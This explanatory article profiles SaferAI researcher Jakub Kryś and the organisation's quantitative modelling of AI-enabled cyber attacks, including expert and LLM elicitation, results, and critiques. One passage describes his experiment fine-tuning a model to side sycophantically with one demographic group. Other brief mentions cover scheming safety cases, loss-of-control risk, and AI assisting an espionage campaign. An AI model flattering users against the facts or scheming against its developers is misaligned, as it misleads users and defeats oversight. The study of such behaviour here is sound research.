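# Jakub Kryś and SaferAI's quantitative modeling of cyber risk from AI misuse

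## Who is Jakub Kryś, and why does SaferAI want to put numbers on AI risk?

Jakub Kryś is a research scientist at SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France that works on risk management for advanced AI. He is best known for his part in a December 2025 technical report. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models, each covering one type of cyber attack. Each model estimates the yearly damage from such attacks, first when the attackers have no meaningful help from AI and then when they use it. Kryś is the fifth of twenty authors. Nine of them did the work at SaferAI, and the others come from companies such as Cisco, from the research organization RAND, and from universities and institutes.

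### From particle physics to AI safety

Kryś trained as a physicist. His doctoral thesis at Durham University, *Techniques for high-multiplicity scattering amplitudes and applications to precision collider physics* (2024), is about scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely a particle collision is to produce a given outcome. They compute amplitudes as a series of ever finer corrections. Kryś worked on the "two-loop" terms, which require a great deal of algebra, and avoided much of it by calculating in finite fields, number systems in which whole numbers wrap around at a prime. He applied the method to three processes, including the production of a Higgs boson with a pair of bottom quarks.

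By October 2025, Kryś was at SaferAI. That month he gave the opening talk in a series run by AI Safety Poland (2025), a community group. According to the group's announcement, he had previously worked on adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs that make models misbehave), compute governance (regulating AI through the chips it needs) and whistleblowing policies.

Kryś documented part of his move between the two fields on the online forum LessWrong. *Not all biases are equal*, from around autumn 2024, describes his project for the AI Safety Fundamentals course on sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user regardless of the facts. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy by training models on invented examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. Kryś reversed this method. He fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on examples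 in which a fictional user gave their age, gender and location, and then an opinion on a statement that was plainly true or false. The training answer always sided with one group, such as the young.

He then tested the model on questions where young users were always wrong and old users always right. Agreement with young users rose from 56% to 93%, and agreement with old users fell from 100% to zero. The training also damaged the model's factual knowledge. When Kryś removed the opinions and asked only whether the statements were true, accuracy dropped sharply, by as much as a factor of three in the version trained on gender. In the version trained on location, agreement with the disfavored group stayed near 50% throughout. Kryś had split the world into eastern and western hemispheres, a division he later called unnatural, and he suspected that the model had few existing prejudices about hemispheres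 for the training to bring out. The project cost about $26.

He also posted a summary of an essay, *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing*. The essay responds to *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to race for superintelligence. The reply disputes that superintelligence will inevitably become a weapon and give the country that builds it unchallengeable dominance. It proposes that countries share the benefits of the most capable AI, and even some of the power over it, as a basis for cooperation between rivals.

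At SaferAI, Kryś has co-written the cyber report, a 2025 report on using language models as estimators, and a September 2026 paper on open problems in the field. He did not co-write the two companion papers that the cyber report builds on, one on risk modeling in other industries and one on the general method.

### SaferAI and its case against capability thresholds

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI and sits on its board. His OECD profile also lists him as a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, which write international and European standards. Henry Papadatos runs the organization and, according to his OECD profile, led the work on its ratings of how well AI developers manage risk. *Inside SaferAI*, the training organization BlueDot Impact's announcement of an event with Papadatos and Kryś, divides SaferAI's work into four streams: risk modeling, ratings and advice to AI companies, technical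 standards, and policy. SaferAI reported in a job advertisement, *Research Scientist*, that it had won a European Commission tender on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, under which it handles the risk modeling and briefs the EU's AI Office. SaferAI therefore has a stake in the success of the approach it recommends.

It criticizes what it calls the "if-then" framework, the usual way leading AI companies handle dangerous capabilities. A company chooses a threshold, tests a model, and applies certain safeguards if the result passes the threshold. OpenAI, for instance, set one threshold at the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats.

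SaferAI's objection to capability thresholds depends on a distinction between hazard and harm. A hazard is a source of possible damage, such as a model's ability to find flaws in software. Harm is the damage itself, such as lost money or deaths. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, and the cyber report expresses it as expected economic damage per year. Capability thresholds are based on hazards. Murray and colleagues argue that a company that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or justify the claim that they are sufficient. Testing capabilities one at a time also leaves out how they combine, how attackers behave and how well their targets are defended. SaferAI also has a more political complaint, that thresholds written in words are open to interpretation and easy to rewrite once they become inconvenient.

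Putting a number on risk would let a regulator check whether a safeguard is sufficient. Suppose that 100 gangs each try a certain attack ten times a year, that one attempt in fifty succeeds, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $1 million a year. If AI lets the gangs try twice as often and doubles their success rate, the expected damage rises to $4 million. A safeguard that stops half the attempts reduces it to $2 million, which is still too high if the regulator has set a limit of $1.5 million. The regulator could not work this out from knowing only that the model had crossed a capability threshold.

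SaferAI still starts from capability tests, because its cyber models take benchmark scores as input and rely on expert judgment to link them to real attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage, so their method, too, leaves open whether a given safeguard is enough. They do claim that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. They also expect other uses, such as helping defenders see where AI helps attackers most and helping evaluators see which tests are missing.

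### The precedent of WASH-1400

SaferAI points to nuclear power as evidence that rough numbers can be worth having. American regulators long treated reactor safety as a qualitative matter. They argued that physical barriers would contain any radioactive release, so even the worst accident would have practically no consequences outside the plant. In 1966 experts concluded that the molten core of a large reactor could break through the barriers. Regulators could then claim only that a severe accident was very unlikely, and they needed probabilities to support that claim.

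The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic attempt to estimate the risk of reactor accidents, known as WASH-1400, in 1975. Its analysts, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system that may or may not work. A fault tree traces a system's failure back to the valves, pumps and human errors that could cause it. By combining the probabilities along the branches, the analysts estimated roughly one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation.

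One technical adviser had asked at the outset, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Many critics thought the answer should have been no. The Commission's own review group concluded in 1978 that the analysts had greatly understated their uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

But WASH-1400 also ranked the causes of accidents, and found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operator mistakes contributed more to the danger than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. In March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

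Probabilistic assessment later became the foundation of nuclear safety regulation. It forced plant operators to write down their unspoken assumptions, and it allowed the Commission to set numerical targets, such as less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. The ranking of causes held up better than the analysts' confidence in their total. This is encouraging for SaferAI because the cyber report presents comparisons, between attack types or between the steps of one attack, as the most useful part of its early results.

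### Valves do not adapt

The best reason to doubt that the nuclear precedent carries over is that attackers, unlike valves, respond to profit. In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, a commenter named Fabien asked Kryś whether the number of attacks wouldn't shoot up once an attack proved very profitable, and whether defenders wouldn't improve their defenses once they were losing too much money.

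In the example of the invented gangs, if AI doubles their success rate and nothing else changes, the damage rises from $1 million to $2 million. If the easier money also attracts twice as many gangs, the damage rises to $4 million. If the victims respond by fixing their security holes, it may fall back to $1 million. Multiplying the factors is correct in each case, but estimating each factor with the others held fixed misses these interactions, and the cyber models treat their factors as independent. The same problem affects the ranking of causes, because an attacker who finds one route blocked can look for another.

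Kryś conceded most of this. He agreed that risks from AI escaping human control differ greatly from the nuclear case, but was "more uncertain" about cyber attacks, where he thought one could at least construct plausible paths to harm. He called the models' static nature "probably the biggest drawback for now." SaferAI could link the factors with copulas, which are functions that join separate probability distributions, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of every link. Kryś was not sure that poor estimates would be better than none.

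Kryś resisted Fabien's alternative of describing a new AI model to experts and asking them directly to estimate the yearly damage. Experts in SaferAI's workshops had said that narrow questions were easier to reason about. But they often interpreted even narrow questions differently, and Kryś worried that a single broad one would lead each expert to imagine a different scenario. He cited research, which he acknowledged was old, that found people made better judgments when a question was broken into parts. Fabien answered that agreement on the parts may hide disagreement about how they fit together, since the modelers choose the structure and the experts might reject it. Kryś granted that SaferAI had not tested the two approaches against each other. He wanted to run both and use the broad estimates to correct the detailed ones, but the team had lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

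That comparison would be valuable because SaferAI lacks the kind of data that nuclear engineers had. Engineers could count how often pumps and valves of the same type failed in many plants over many years. Nobody has a comparable record of attacks by criminals who use next year's AI. The case for writing assumptions down still holds without such data, but the accuracy of the totals is much more doubtful.

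### Four papers in one year

SaferAI built up to the cyber models in stages. In February 2025 it published a risk management framework for frontier AI, meant to close the gap between how AI developers and older industries manage risk. The other three papers followed in December.

In the first of these, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reviewed established techniques, including the event and fault trees of WASH-1400, and considered how to adapt them to AI. They define risk modeling as combining scenario building, which traces causes from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of how likely and severe each path is. In AI they found scattered pieces of this, such as capability benchmarks, partial quantitative studies and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) then turned the two activities into a general procedure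 for AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for systematic modeling of harms.

The cyber report is the first full application of the method. Cyber crime was a suitable first case because it already causes damage on the order of hundreds of billions of dollars, and because AI systems meaningfully helped real attackers during 2025. The authors sorted possible attacks by attacker, target and route, and chose nine with advice from four cybersecurity experts. The attackers range from amateurs upward on a five-level scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. OC5 covers the priority operations of the most capable state institutions.

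For each scenario, Murray and colleagues separated the risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how cyber attacks proceed, to break down the probability of success by the steps an attacker has to complete. They drew values for a world without AI from threat intelligence and past cases, and an expert checked them. No one had measured how each value would change if the attackers had an AI able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, so they asked cybersecurity experts and, as an experiment, language models playing the part of experts.

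## How did experts and language models estimate the effect of AI?

SaferAI collected the experts' estimates with a procedure meant to limit common errors of judgment. It also used language models because suitable experts are scarce and work slowly.

### A pilot on one risk factor

In March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues published a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, which Kryś did not co-author. For the study, they held a two-hour online workshop about a criminal gang that attacks a large American company, and considered only the step in which the gang creates and deploys malware. They told participants that the gang has a 25% chance of success at this step without AI, a figure that professional forecasters had supplied for another study.

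They then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench records the fastest human team's time on each puzzle, and for these five the times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, participants estimated how likely the gang was to succeed if that was the hardest task its language model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise it.

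The participants estimated that the language models of the time raised the gang's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, the estimates ran from 40% to 65%, largely because the two discussion groups disagreed. Group A reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so such a model would help them a great deal. Group B argued that the tasks are tidy and isolated while real malware development is messy, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well.

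Discussion widened this split. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest humans about four hours, the first answers averaged 52% in Group A and 34% in Group B. After discussion, Group A's average rose to 58% and Group B's fell to 33%. One member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%, and might well have stayed lower in Group B.

These averages also come from very few people. Of the twenty experts invited, nine attended, two left halfway through, and the organizers discarded the answers of two more who had misunderstood the question. That left three people in Group A and two in Group B for the harder puzzles. Some participants felt pushed to raise their number each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Others asked about details the scenario left out, such as how good the company's defenses were and how long the gang had. Murray and colleagues concluded that experts needed more detailed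 scenarios and tests that looked more like real attacks, and that more puzzles of the same kind would not help.

### The Delphi study

For the cyber report, Murray and colleagues gave experts a more detailed scenario and far more time. In the scenario, about ten criminals with roughly $1 million in resources break into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing web application. They steal the company's data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The study cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

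Both the pilot and this study followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). It is a variant of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. A traditional Delphi study may continue for several rounds until the experts converge, but IDEA has one discussion to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and does not require agreement.

In the "investigate" step, each expert worked alone. They typically estimated the probability that the gang completes a certain step of the attack, given a language model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. People tend to be overconfident when they must give a range for a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%. Under IDEA, they instead choose a range and then state how confident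 they are in it.

Counting each step of the attack as a separate factor, the scenario had ten factors to estimate, each at five levels of AI capability. In each round, every expert had to give 200 numbers across 50 questions, along with written reasons. SaferAI had shortened the list of factors by leaving out steps that attackers complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

The experts then discussed one another's numbers and reasons in an online meeting led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Afterwards, each expert worked alone again to give a second, final set of estimates. To combine these, SaferAI fitted a probability distribution to each answer and ran a simulation that draws on one randomly chosen expert at a time, so the final spread of results still reflects the estimates of a single pessimistic expert.

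### What the experts' answers showed

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, which may reflect real uncertainty about what a very capable AI would change. Unlike quantities, probabilities cannot exceed 1, which limits how far estimates can differ, so the closer agreement on probabilities is weak evidence that the experts knew more about them.

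Their estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from bug bounty programs, than on Cybench. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether this was because BountyBench is more informative about real attacks or because the five tasks they took from it cover a wider range of difficulty. A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, which would mean that AI hinders attackers. Another gave the same value at all five levels of capability, which could be a mistake or a deliberate judgment that the factor does not depend on AI's technical skill.

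The team also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with their peers. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation, across all answers, between the width of the expert's range and the distance of the expert's best guess from the group's average. A correlation near 1 means that the expert consistently gave wider ranges when further from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

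So a narrow range meant different things from different experts, but the simulation uses the ranges as given. The scores cannot show who was right, because they use the group's average as a guide to the truth, which makes sense only if all the experts are equally well informed. An expert who knows something the others don't should give a confident estimate far from the average, but would get a low score despite this good judgment. The report acknowledges that all nine could share the same error. The calculation also uses the width of the range but ignores the stated confidence, so an expert who is only 60% sure of a narrow range looks as bold as one who is 95% sure.

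### Language models in the role of experts

At the same price and pace, human estimates for the other eight scenarios would have cost about $80,000 and taken more than a year if done one after another. SaferAI used LLM estimators instead. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, descriptions of five cybersecurity experts to imitate. Each prompt also included the baseline values and instructions to break the benchmark task into steps and judge their difficulty. The model then produced a first estimate, examined what its confidence range implied, and gave a final answer. SaferAI used only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

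Kryś worked on validating this method in the 2025 report on LLM estimators, which he wrote with Otter Quarks, Alejandro Tlaie Boria, Campos and Papadatos. In those earlier experiments, the estimators' answers resembled those of the more cautious human experts.

Both the nine experts and the LLM estimators worked on the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. The LLM probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. The LLM estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its factors. If the LLM estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 60% below the experts', the resulting total is about one-sixteenth as large. In SaferAI's results, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger with the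 experts' estimates than with the LLM estimates.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because the five descriptions were too similar. The prompt told them to assume that an AI able to solve a given task could also solve all the easier ones, so a harder task should never have led to a lower estimate of how much AI helps attackers, but sometimes it did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant a task was to the attack, or may have judged its difficulty more accurately than SaferAI's ranking did. The humans' answers may have been smoother partly because they saw all the tasks at once.

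The language models' agreement with nine people on one ransomware scenario is weak evidence for using the method on eight others, which range from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. The report describes LLM estimators as experimental and calls for testing them where the true answer is known.

### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), two researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, ran such tests in *Scalable Delphi*. They built panels of five simulated experts using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Another instance of the model acted as mediator and summarized the arguments between rounds. Mario Fritz also co-authored the cyber report, so this check is not fully independent.

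The researchers first tested the panel on quantities with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, gave the panel descriptions and scores of the other agents, and asked it to estimate the missing score. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.87 and 0.95 across three benchmarks. The models do not seem to have relied on memory. When the researchers asked them to recall Cybench scores without any context, the average error was 13 to 19 percentage points, compared with under 5 in the main test. But estimating a missing score from the scores of similar agents is much easier than estimating what criminals will do with an AI that does not exist yet.

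Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the pilot's malware questions. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The paper presents this as a sign of agreement with human experts, but the same figures imply that GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to Group A's than to those of Group B, the skeptics, from which they differed by at least 11.6 points on average.

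A revised version of the paper adds a repeat of SaferAI's main Delphi study. Each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. The panels again stayed close to the human experts on probabilities and diverged on counts, especially for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task:

| Median estimate for the hardest task | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
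|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of the number of attacks, and Claude Opus 4.1's is about 13 times higher than the humans'. SaferAI had found that its own estimator, also a Claude model, gave estimates that were too low. So language models are not consistently cautious, and SaferAI could not correct their estimates with a fixed adjustment. The written reasons do not explain the gap, because both panels named the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but gave very different numbers.

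In another case, the researchers did find the cause. The worksheet for the ransom question stated that 30% of victims pay, and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to make clear it covered only victims who pay, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

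A misread worksheet may also explain some of the apparent caution in SaferAI's result. The $165,000 figure is exactly 70% below $550,000, and 70% is the largest gap that SaferAI reported between its estimator and the humans. Lorenz and Fritz did not rerun SaferAI's own estimator, so the match could be a coincidence.

The panel discussion made the error worse. One of the simulated experts running on Claude Opus 4.1 had read the original question correctly, as the humans did, and answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, this expert cut its answer to $275,000 in the next round, moving toward the consensus and away from the correct reading.

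The choice of model also affects the estimates more than the choice of persona does. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models barely changed. Five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are therefore a poor substitute for five independent opinions, and the spread among their estimates probably understates the real uncertainty.

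### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

The ransom question is also relevant to a proposal by Fabien, a commenter, to ask experts directly for the total yearly damage. Fabien expected experts to account for the effects that matter most, including those missing from the model, such as governments intervening once losses become extreme.

Kryś preferred narrow questions, but he was unsure whether they are still better once the model combines the answers into a total. SaferAI's comparison of human and LLM estimators supports that doubt, because the two groups agreed closely on probabilities but the resulting increases in total risk differed by a factor of ten.

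One of Kryś's arguments for an explicit model does not depend on the total being accurate. SaferAI wants to know where the risk comes from as well as how large it is, and a single figure for yearly damage shows only its size. SaferAI could also ask the experts what they think drives the total, but Kryś argued that an explicit model makes it clearer where they disagree.

Kryś worried that experts answering the broad question would imagine different scenarios, and narrow questions have not always prevented this. Two participants in the pilot misunderstood a question about a single step, and eight of the ten simulated experts misread the one about ransoms. But Lorenz and Fritz could trace the ransom error to one line of a worksheet and fix it. The error would have been much harder to find if the panels had given only a total.

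Kryś admitted that a shared scenario might not be desirable. If each expert imagines a different attack, the average of their estimates reflects many possible assumptions, much as a crowd's average guess can be more accurate than most of the individual guesses. He had no good counterargument, and SaferAI had not tested the idea.

The two agreed more about benchmarks. Fabien doubted that anyone could infer much about the likely impact of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview from its benchmark scores, and would prefer the broad question even if experts had a detailed description of the model. Kryś said that relying on two cybersecurity benchmarks was probably the main limitation of the current approach. Some experts had told SaferAI that the task they were shown had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate. Asking for the total would not solve this problem if the experts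 still had only benchmark scores to go on.

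## What did the models find, and what has SaferAI done since?

SaferAI ran each of its nine models in three settings. In the first, attackers have no useful AI, and in the other two, they have unrestricted access to it. The late-2025 setting represents the best AI of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and OpenAI's Codex agent solved 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The saturated setting represents an AI that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks.

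The nine scenarios are amateur phishing, data theft using bought passwords, the sale of stolen passwords to other criminals, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small firms, ransomware against large firms, sabotage of a regional power utility, sabotage of a much larger one, and espionage by a leading state. For eight of them, the only estimates of AI's effect come from language models.

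In the late-2025 setting, Murray and colleagues found that expected yearly damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur phishing, because the LLM estimators judged that existing AI could write convincing personal emails and gather information about victims. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms.

Expected damage was higher still in the saturated setting, where the AI can solve every benchmark task. For sabotage of a large utility, the estimators thought that late-2025 AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a saturated AI probably could. The attackers' skill did not predict how much they gained from AI.

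The report shows its ratios for most scenarios only in bar charts, but it lists the LLM estimates in full for ransomware against small firms. The table shows the most likely value of each factor. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, and the damage includes the ransom multiplied by the chance that the victim pays.

| Ransomware against small firms | Baseline | Late-2025 setting | Saturated setting |
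|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Product of the four | $104 million | $260 million | $590 million |

By this rough calculation, AI multiplies the damage by 2.5 in the late-2025 setting and by 5.7 in the saturated one. Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values in this way is statistically unsound, and compare means instead. In the late-2025 setting, their simulation's 90% range for total annual damage is $9 million to $1.7 billion, a roughly 200-fold spread.

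### Why the estimates fell in two scenarios

The LLM estimators' rationale for both falls was that the AI tools of 2025 would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. For large-firm ransomware, this reduced the estimated ransom. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell slightly, and the reductions compounded.

The second reason is that the estimators often replaced the baseline ranges they saw with narrower, more symmetric ones. Many baseline values had a long upper tail, meaning a small chance of a very large number, so this had the side effect of lowering the mean.

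Suppose the most likely ransom in a baseline is $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $15 million. For quantities like this, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest value, all divided by six. The mean is therefore (1 + 8 + 15) / 6, or $4 million. An estimator then judges that AI raises the most likely ransom to $2.5 million, but gives a range of only $2 million to $3 million. The new mean is (2 + 10 + 3) / 6, or $2.5 million. Expected damage falls by more than a third, even though the estimator thought AI would make the typical attack worse.

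The same effect lowered individual factors in three other scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed it. SaferAI's results may therefore understate AI's effect in some of the seven scenarios where damage rose.

The friction argument is weak for expert attackers, who can stop using a tool that doesn't help them. The estimators acknowledged that a leading state's hackers could probably limit the problem. There is also some evidence against the argument. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. SaferAI's scenario concerns a different technique, malware that keeps rewriting itself, and one campaign cannot show that total damage rose. But the campaign makes it hard to believe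 that AI was a net hindrance to state hackers at the time.

### Better attacks, more attacks and bigger targets

Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways AI can help attackers. "Efficacy uplift" is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the chance without it. In the late-2025 setting, it was above 1 in every scenario except data theft and espionage. It was higher in the saturated setting, except for espionage, where it barely changed.

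"Volume uplift" is the same ratio for the number of attacks (attackers multiplied by attempts per attacker). It was largest for phishing and data theft. In the data theft scenario, late-2025 AI led to many more attacks without making each one more likely to succeed. A company that measured only how well its model performs a single attack would miss this increase.

"Target uplift" means that attackers can take on larger and better-defended victims. It has no simple formula, so SaferAI built two pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in the size of the target. In the ransomware pair, AI attracted more gangs to small firms but hardly any to large ones, which gives no sign of target uplift. In the sabotage pair, the number of attackers grew more for the large utility than for the regional one, especially between the late-2025 and saturated settings. But successful attacks on the large utility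 grew less, so more attackers may try bigger targets without succeeding much more often.

### Which factors and steps drive the increase

To find out what causes the increase in each scenario, SaferAI used Shapley attribution, a method for dividing a total among the factors that jointly produce it. Because the four factors multiply, their logarithms add up, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its own growth divided by the logarithm of the growth in total damage. In the late-2025 setting in the table above, the chance of success grows by a factor of about 1.7 and total damage by about 2.5. Dividing the logarithms gives the chance of success roughly 59% of the increase. The number of gangs accounts for 20%, the damage per attack for 13% and the number of attempts for 8%.

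No factor dominated across all nine scenarios. A factor that was crucial in one scenario was often unimportant in another, or even decreased in value. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The LLM estimators' explanation was that more frequent attempts raise the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure, and AI does not remove either limit.

SaferAI also broke down the change in the chance of success by tactic, using the 14 attacker objectives in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The report's summary lists three tactics that AI helps most: initial access (getting into a system), execution (running malicious code) and impact (final damage, such as encrypting files). The body of the report adds lateral movement (spreading to other machines) and privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's powers). Neither list is a reliable ranking. For example, initial access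 was among the largest contributors in many scenarios but became less likely to succeed in others, possibly because of the same narrow ranges.

### How the bottlenecks shift

The results for ransomware against small firms are better grounded, because human experts also made estimates for that scenario. SaferAI used the experts' numbers in an online post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, to look for bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers fail most often.

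Without AI, privilege escalation was a bigger bottleneck than lateral movement. In the late-2025 setting the order reversed, because AI helped a lot with privilege escalation and little with lateral movement. Initial access was the second-largest bottleneck in both cases. In the saturated setting it became less important, and privilege escalation and lateral movement became relatively harder. A firm that plans its defenses around today's bottlenecks may therefore have to revise those defenses as AI improves.

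However, the reversal may be fragile. SaferAI's most likely baseline values are 70% for privilege escalation and 65% for lateral movement, which would make lateral movement the bigger bottleneck even without AI. Privilege escalation has the wider range, reaching down to 25%, which may explain why it comes out as harder without AI.

Total damage in this scenario depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, in line with the experts' steeper estimates for BountyBench. SaferAI attributes this to BountyBench's harder and more realistic tasks, but the model's design probably contributes too. SaferAI linked BountyBench to the number of gangs, the number of attempts and three early steps of the attack. It linked Cybench to later steps and to the damage, and acknowledged that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark. To separate the two explanations, SaferAI would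 have to ask experts to estimate the same factor from each benchmark.

### How far the numbers can be used

Murray and colleagues are right to be cautious about their exact figures, because SaferAI had not compared the models with records of real incidents when it published them. It did check the baseline for ransomware against small firms. In the model, ten gangs of ten people together collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. At the same rate per person, the roughly 3,000 people in this line of work would collect about $600 million. The research firm Chainalysis put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The baseline is therefore plausible, but the check does not cover the effect of AI.

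The late-2025 setting is also out of date. Halstead and Righetti (2026) report in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that AI's ability to develop exploits improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The saturated setting is probably now the better guide to what the most capable models could do for an attacker.

This creates a new problem, because SaferAI deliberately chose benchmarks that the AI of 2025 could not fully solve. Once an AI solves every task, the models give the same estimate whether it barely solved them or could do far more. In an online discussion, Kryś said the team was adding other indicators, such as tests on simulated networks, records of how AI systems behave during tests, and incident databases.

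### SaferAI's work since the cyber report

SaferAI promised in its online post to release all nine models with their full estimates within months, and it published the code for its LLM estimators. It had begun to apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the subject of its European Commission tender. It was also helping AI safety institutes and the Commission develop their own risk models.

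SaferAI planned to work next on loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. Kryś told a commenter that the team was taking a very different and more qualitative approach to this risk. This significantly limits the original ambition, because the cyber models take their baseline from past attacks and loss of control has no comparable record.

SaferAI has also moved toward assessing particular systems. In July 2026 it published lessons from an external review of Google DeepMind's safety case that a model cannot scheme (secretly work against its developers). In August it published a risk evaluation of the language model GLM-5.2.

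### The open problems paper

Kryś's most recent work on risk modeling is *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026), a paper with ten co-authors from SaferAI, the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. Kryś helped draft the section on open questions.

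The paper compares SaferAI's approach with the one that Jackson, Raman and other Berkeley researchers proposed in January. SaferAI starts from an attack and estimates its yearly damage, whereas the Berkeley group starts from a decision, such as whether to pause a model's release, and estimates how likely it is that the risk has crossed the threshold for that decision.

Both use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show what each variable's probability depends on. SaferAI's networks are simple chains in which each step depends on the one before and on a benchmark score. The Berkeley networks can include many interacting causes, such as the victim's defenses, and researchers can update the networks with new evidence. The Berkeley report illustrates this with phishing.

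The added detail requires many more estimates. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others of the same kind needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their values, and experts would have to supply most of them. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The Berkeley approach therefore does not solve what Kryś considers the biggest drawback of SaferAI's models, which is that they treat behavior as fixed.

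Most workshop participants expected the field to need several models. If two models built on different assumptions give different totals but rank the same safeguard first, a regulator has good reason to start with that safeguard. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models this way.

Participants also saw many current estimates as lower bounds on the total risk, because any set of scenarios leaves some attacks out. Lower bounds can still help to rank dangers, but they are less suited to setting risk limits, which is one of the main uses that SaferAI has proposed for its work. A regulator who wants to keep risk below a limit needs an upper bound. Otherwise, a model could appear to meet the limit only because the scenarios leave out the most damaging attack.

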